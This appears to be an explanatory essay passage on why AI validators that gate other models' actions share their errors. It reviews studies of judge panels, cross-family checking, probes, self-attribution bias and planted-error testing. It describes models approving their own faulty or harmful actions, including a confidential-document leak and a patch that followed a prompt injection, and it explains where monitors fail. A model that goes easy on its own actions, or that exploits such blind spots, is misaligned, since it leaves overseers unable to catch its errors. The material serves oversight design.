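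Goel and colleagues measured how much models agree beyond what chance would produce. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. The measure adjusts for this and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each one with models from other developers in the same group, and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

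Some of this similarity may come from errors in the answer keys, since two accurate models would both be marked wrong for the same right answer. Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend, because models' answers were only slightly more similar on harder questions. All these models date from early 2025 or before. If the trend has continued, upgrading the proposer and validator together will lead to fewer mistakes, but the validator will share a larger fraction of those that remain.

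Adding more judges does little about this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A *family* here is a line of related models from one developer, such as Llama or Qwen. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli converts the average correlation $\bar\rho$ between $n$ judges into an equivalent number of independent votes:

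$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed among themselves, so some of the shared errors are matters of opinion. But the panel was also equivalent to only about two independent votes on a different kind of task, choosing the better of two answers.

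### Mixing model families

Developers often try to avoid shared errors by choosing a validator from a different model family than the proposer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested how much this helps by having 15 open models from five families judge claims from existing datasets. The study took each model's verdicts both from its yes-or-no output and from linear probes, which read a model's activations the same way as the probes in Anthropic's chatbot filter.

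With one type of probe, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. That is a real reduction, but both models accepted the same false claim almost as often across families (8.9%) as within them (9.8%). With another type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 within families to 0.35 across them, while the share of false claims that both models accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

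The formula shows why the benefit is so small. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of them. A correlation of 0.36 adds 5.8 percentage points and a correlation of 0.26 adds 4.2, so changing families reduces the overlap by less than two points. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%. A team therefore learns much more by measuring the pair it plans to use than by just checking that the two models come from different developers.

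Accuracy made a bigger difference. Reading the models with probes instead of using their text answers reduced the share of false claims that both accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the text answers' errors, so almost all of the gain came from each probe making fewer errors. The comparison favors the probes because they were trained on labeled claims, while the models had to answer yes or no without preparation or reasoning.

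### Counting shared errors without an answer key

All these measurements require someone to know the right answers, which is rarely possible for live proposals. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to count some shared errors without that knowledge. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one is true, and ask each model about the two claims separately. If a model agrees that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72, one of its answers must be wrong. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, and this shared error can be counted without knowing which claim is false.

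Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both models also accept the true claim. Those six contradictions are visible, so the researchers know that the models share errors on at least 6% of the pairs.

In the other four, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Analyzing the verdicts cannot reveal these errors, because the verdicts would be the same if the accepted claim were true and the rejected one false.

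The method therefore finds the fewest shared errors when models are consistent, as a good validator should be. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that the method caught between 30% and 78% of shared errors in text outputs, depending on the dataset. For probes, the figure was as low as 5%. A result of zero could mean either that two models never err together or that they consistently hold the same misconceptions.

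A team could try this on a gate by asking two validators, in separate sessions, whether a command touches only the user's files and whether it touches anybody else's. If the answer to both questions is yes, at least one answer must be wrong. But this is guaranteed only if exactly one of the two statements is true, and writing such pairs for real proposals would take care. Gorbett and colleagues built their pairs from the structure of existing datasets.

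The experiments also leave out part of what happens at a gate, where a validator judges work that it or another model produced. The two models judged claims that neither had written.

### Going easy on one's own work

A model that checks its own work can fail in two ways. Suppose it proposes deleting files that belong to a colleague, then approves the deletion. The cause may be shared ignorance, where the model lacks information about who owns the files and would approve the same command from anyone. Or it may be leniency, where the model can detect the danger in somebody else's command but overlooks it in its own. An experimenter can separate the two by keeping the action the same and changing only whose action it appears to be.

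In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code patches and the actions of software agents. In the baseline condition, the patch or action appeared in the user's message at the start of a new conversation. In another, it appeared in the model's own previous message. In a third, the model produced it and rated it in the same message.

One test used patches that the model had written itself. In the baseline, a correct patch had a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than a faulty one. This fell to 92% when the patch was in the model's previous turn and to 89% when the model rated it in the same message, mostly because the model rated faulty patches too highly. In another test, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a prompt injection. In a few cases, Claude Opus 4 rated the risk of leaking a confidential document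 at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak was its own earlier action.

Telling a model that it had written a patch had no such effect by itself. Its ratings of the same insecure patches typically stayed within half a point of each other, out of ten, whether the prompt attributed the patches to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. Changing the prompt to say "another model wrote this" therefore does not fix the problem. The effect depends on whether the action appears in the model's own turns in the conversation.

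The bias was much weaker, and often absent, when a different model had written the patch in the judge's turn. A team that tests its validator on a fixed collection of patches from elsewhere could therefore easily miss the bias. It may measure the 99% figure and then get 89% in use. Giving the model more room to reason didn't reliably reduce the bias. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the size of the effect in a day-long agent session is unknown.

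Judging the action in a new conversation avoids the problem, and both auto mode and Auto-review already do this. But the validator still lacks any knowledge the proposer lacks, because both are the same model. OpenAI's code reviewer is built on the same model as its coding agent, so it could still miss errors for this reason.

### A fresh session or a different model

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared the options directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), and five errors were then planted in each, for a total of 150. Song had Claude review the work both in the session where it was written and in a fresh one, and had other developers' models review it too. The table gives averages per review.

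| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, same session | 28% | 26% |
| Claude, second review in the same session | 23% | 21% |
| Claude, fresh session | 27% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 34% |

The fresh session reduced false alarms slightly but didn't find more errors, and overall it wasn't significantly better than the first review in the same session. This seems to conflict with the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found, but the errors here were planted, not made by Claude while writing. Leniency seems to apply mainly to a model's own mistakes, so planted errors may not trigger it.

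According to the logs from Song's test, Claude planted the errors itself, in separate sessions, and then failed to find about three-quarters of them. It evidently could recognize these as errors but didn't notice them while reviewing, so ignorance probably wasn't the main problem here either. A second reviewer helps with this kind of miss if it pays attention to different parts of the work.

A fresh Claude session and a GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh Claude sessions found 64 (42.7%). However, the GPT-5.4 review found 64 by itself. On the 145 errors where Song could compare them, the mixed pair found 82 and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the gain may therefore have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

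The two models' misses also overlapped more than they would by chance. Claude missed 94 errors in this comparison and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If the misses had been independent, the models would have shared about 54 of them, but they shared 65. The joint-error formula gives a correlation of about 0.31, close to what Gorbett and colleagues found for mixed pairs on a very different task.

Song's figures are rough. A program matched findings to planted errors by line number and keywords, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. All the work was in Korean, but most of the fresh Claude reviews in the run used for the two-review comparison were in English, so the program may have undercounted the errors Claude found. It also counted reports of real errors as false alarms if nobody had planted those errors.

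A larger study found a clearer advantage to using a different model as the validator. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 models solve problems from nine benchmarks and check their own and one another's solutions. They measured how much more often accepted solutions were right than solutions overall. For example, if a model solves 70% of problems and 85% of the solutions the validator accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. The gain was smallest when models checked their own solutions, larger when the validator was another model from the same family, and largest when it was from a different family.

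This ranking results partly from how gain is measured. A model that solves 95% of problems can gain at most five points from checking its own answers, but up to 40 points when it checks a model that solves 60%. In other families, the strongest models had mostly weaker models to check, so their gains there would have been larger in any case. Many of the strongest models also check their work while solving, which leaves fewer errors for a second check to find. Qwen3 did so in 96% of its solutions, based on a count of phrases such as "let me check".

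Another of their results is better evidence because it concerns false acceptances, which don't depend on how much room there is to improve. The validator accepted wrong solutions more often when its own written solutions were more similar to the proposer's, whether or not the two models came from the same family.

Lu and colleagues advise teams to choose a validator that reasons differently from the proposer, but Gorbett and colleagues found that using a validator from a different model family barely helped. The difference probably comes from what the models had to check. In Lu's study, the validator read a solution with its reasoning, and a model may find an argument convincing when it resembles the one it would have written. The models in Gorbett's study judged claims without any reasoning attached, which left shared ignorance as the only source of shared errors.

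The two studies also used different kinds of questions. In Lu and colleagues' study, validators helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles and least with tasks that depended on remembering facts, for which the verification gap is narrow. Gorbett's datasets consisted mostly of factual claims and questions about short texts. A validator from a different model family should therefore help more with checking a derivation than with checking a date. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by giving the same pairs of models both kinds of task.

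### Choosing a remedy

A gate should use a fresh conversation even if the same model does the checking, because this removes the leniency and takes almost no extra compute. Asking a follow-up question in the old conversation saves some compute, since the model has already processed the text, but the saving is unlikely to be worth the extra mistakes.

If two validators are equally accurate and cost the same, the one from a different model family than the proposer is the better choice, but how much it will help is hard to predict. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, used a panel of 21 judges, some of which were the same model with different prompts. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Even so, the 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. *Agreement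 Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open models were worth about 3.5 independent votes, and that differences in family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove the shared errors. A team should therefore count unanimous agreement among ten such judges as only three or four independent votes.

A more accurate validator lowers both terms of the joint-error formula, and Gorbett's probes lowered the first. But a team can't assume that a more expensive model will correct a cheaper one's errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested escalating cases to language models from Jev, a fast classifier that grades work against a list of criteria and returns only probabilities. In the cases where Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time. If the errors had been independent, the verdicts would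 have matched about 50% of the time.

The same vendors' higher-priced models also repeated these errors. Escalating Jev's least confident verdicts to one of them raised accuracy by at most 1.7 points over the best single judge, even when the researchers set the cutoffs using the right answers. Some of the shared errors may reflect a difference in grading standards, since Jev and the language models mostly gave lower grades than the human raters. In such a case, escalation still saves money but doesn't make the final verdicts much more reliable.

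Outside evidence, such as a bank's own record of a disputed payment, can expose an error even when the validator shares the proposer's beliefs. If every model in the debate about the bank account misread the $50 deposit, a program that added up the bank's records would still get the right total. Where such evidence exists, it's usually a better use of money than another opinion.

Whichever remedy a team chooses, it needs to measure how much of the blind spot remains. One way is to plant known errors among ordinary proposals and record which ones each validator misses. Suppose a team plants 400 errors, and each of two validators misses 40, including 16 that both miss. If their misses were independent, both would miss only about four of the same errors. The correlation between their misses is therefore roughly 0.33, and about 4% of errors like these would get past both. With only 16 joint misses,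 the true rate could be from about 2% to 6%, and a reliable estimate for two very good validators would require thousands of planted errors.

Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Leniency appears mainly towards a model's own work, so if the same model proposes and validates, it should write the faulty examples, and the validator should receive them just as it receives live proposals. The team has to remove any planted error the validator approves before it takes effect.

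Shared ignorance is harder to test this way, because someone has to know that a statement is wrong to plant it. If a model writes the planted errors, as in Song's experiment, the test will omit any false statement that the model treats as true. People who know the subject can supply some of the missing cases. Another good source is mistakes discovered only after a validator approved them, such as the CRBugBench bugs that human reviewers let through. A test built from such mistakes comes closer to the real blind spot, but it still can't include errors that nobody has noticed yet.
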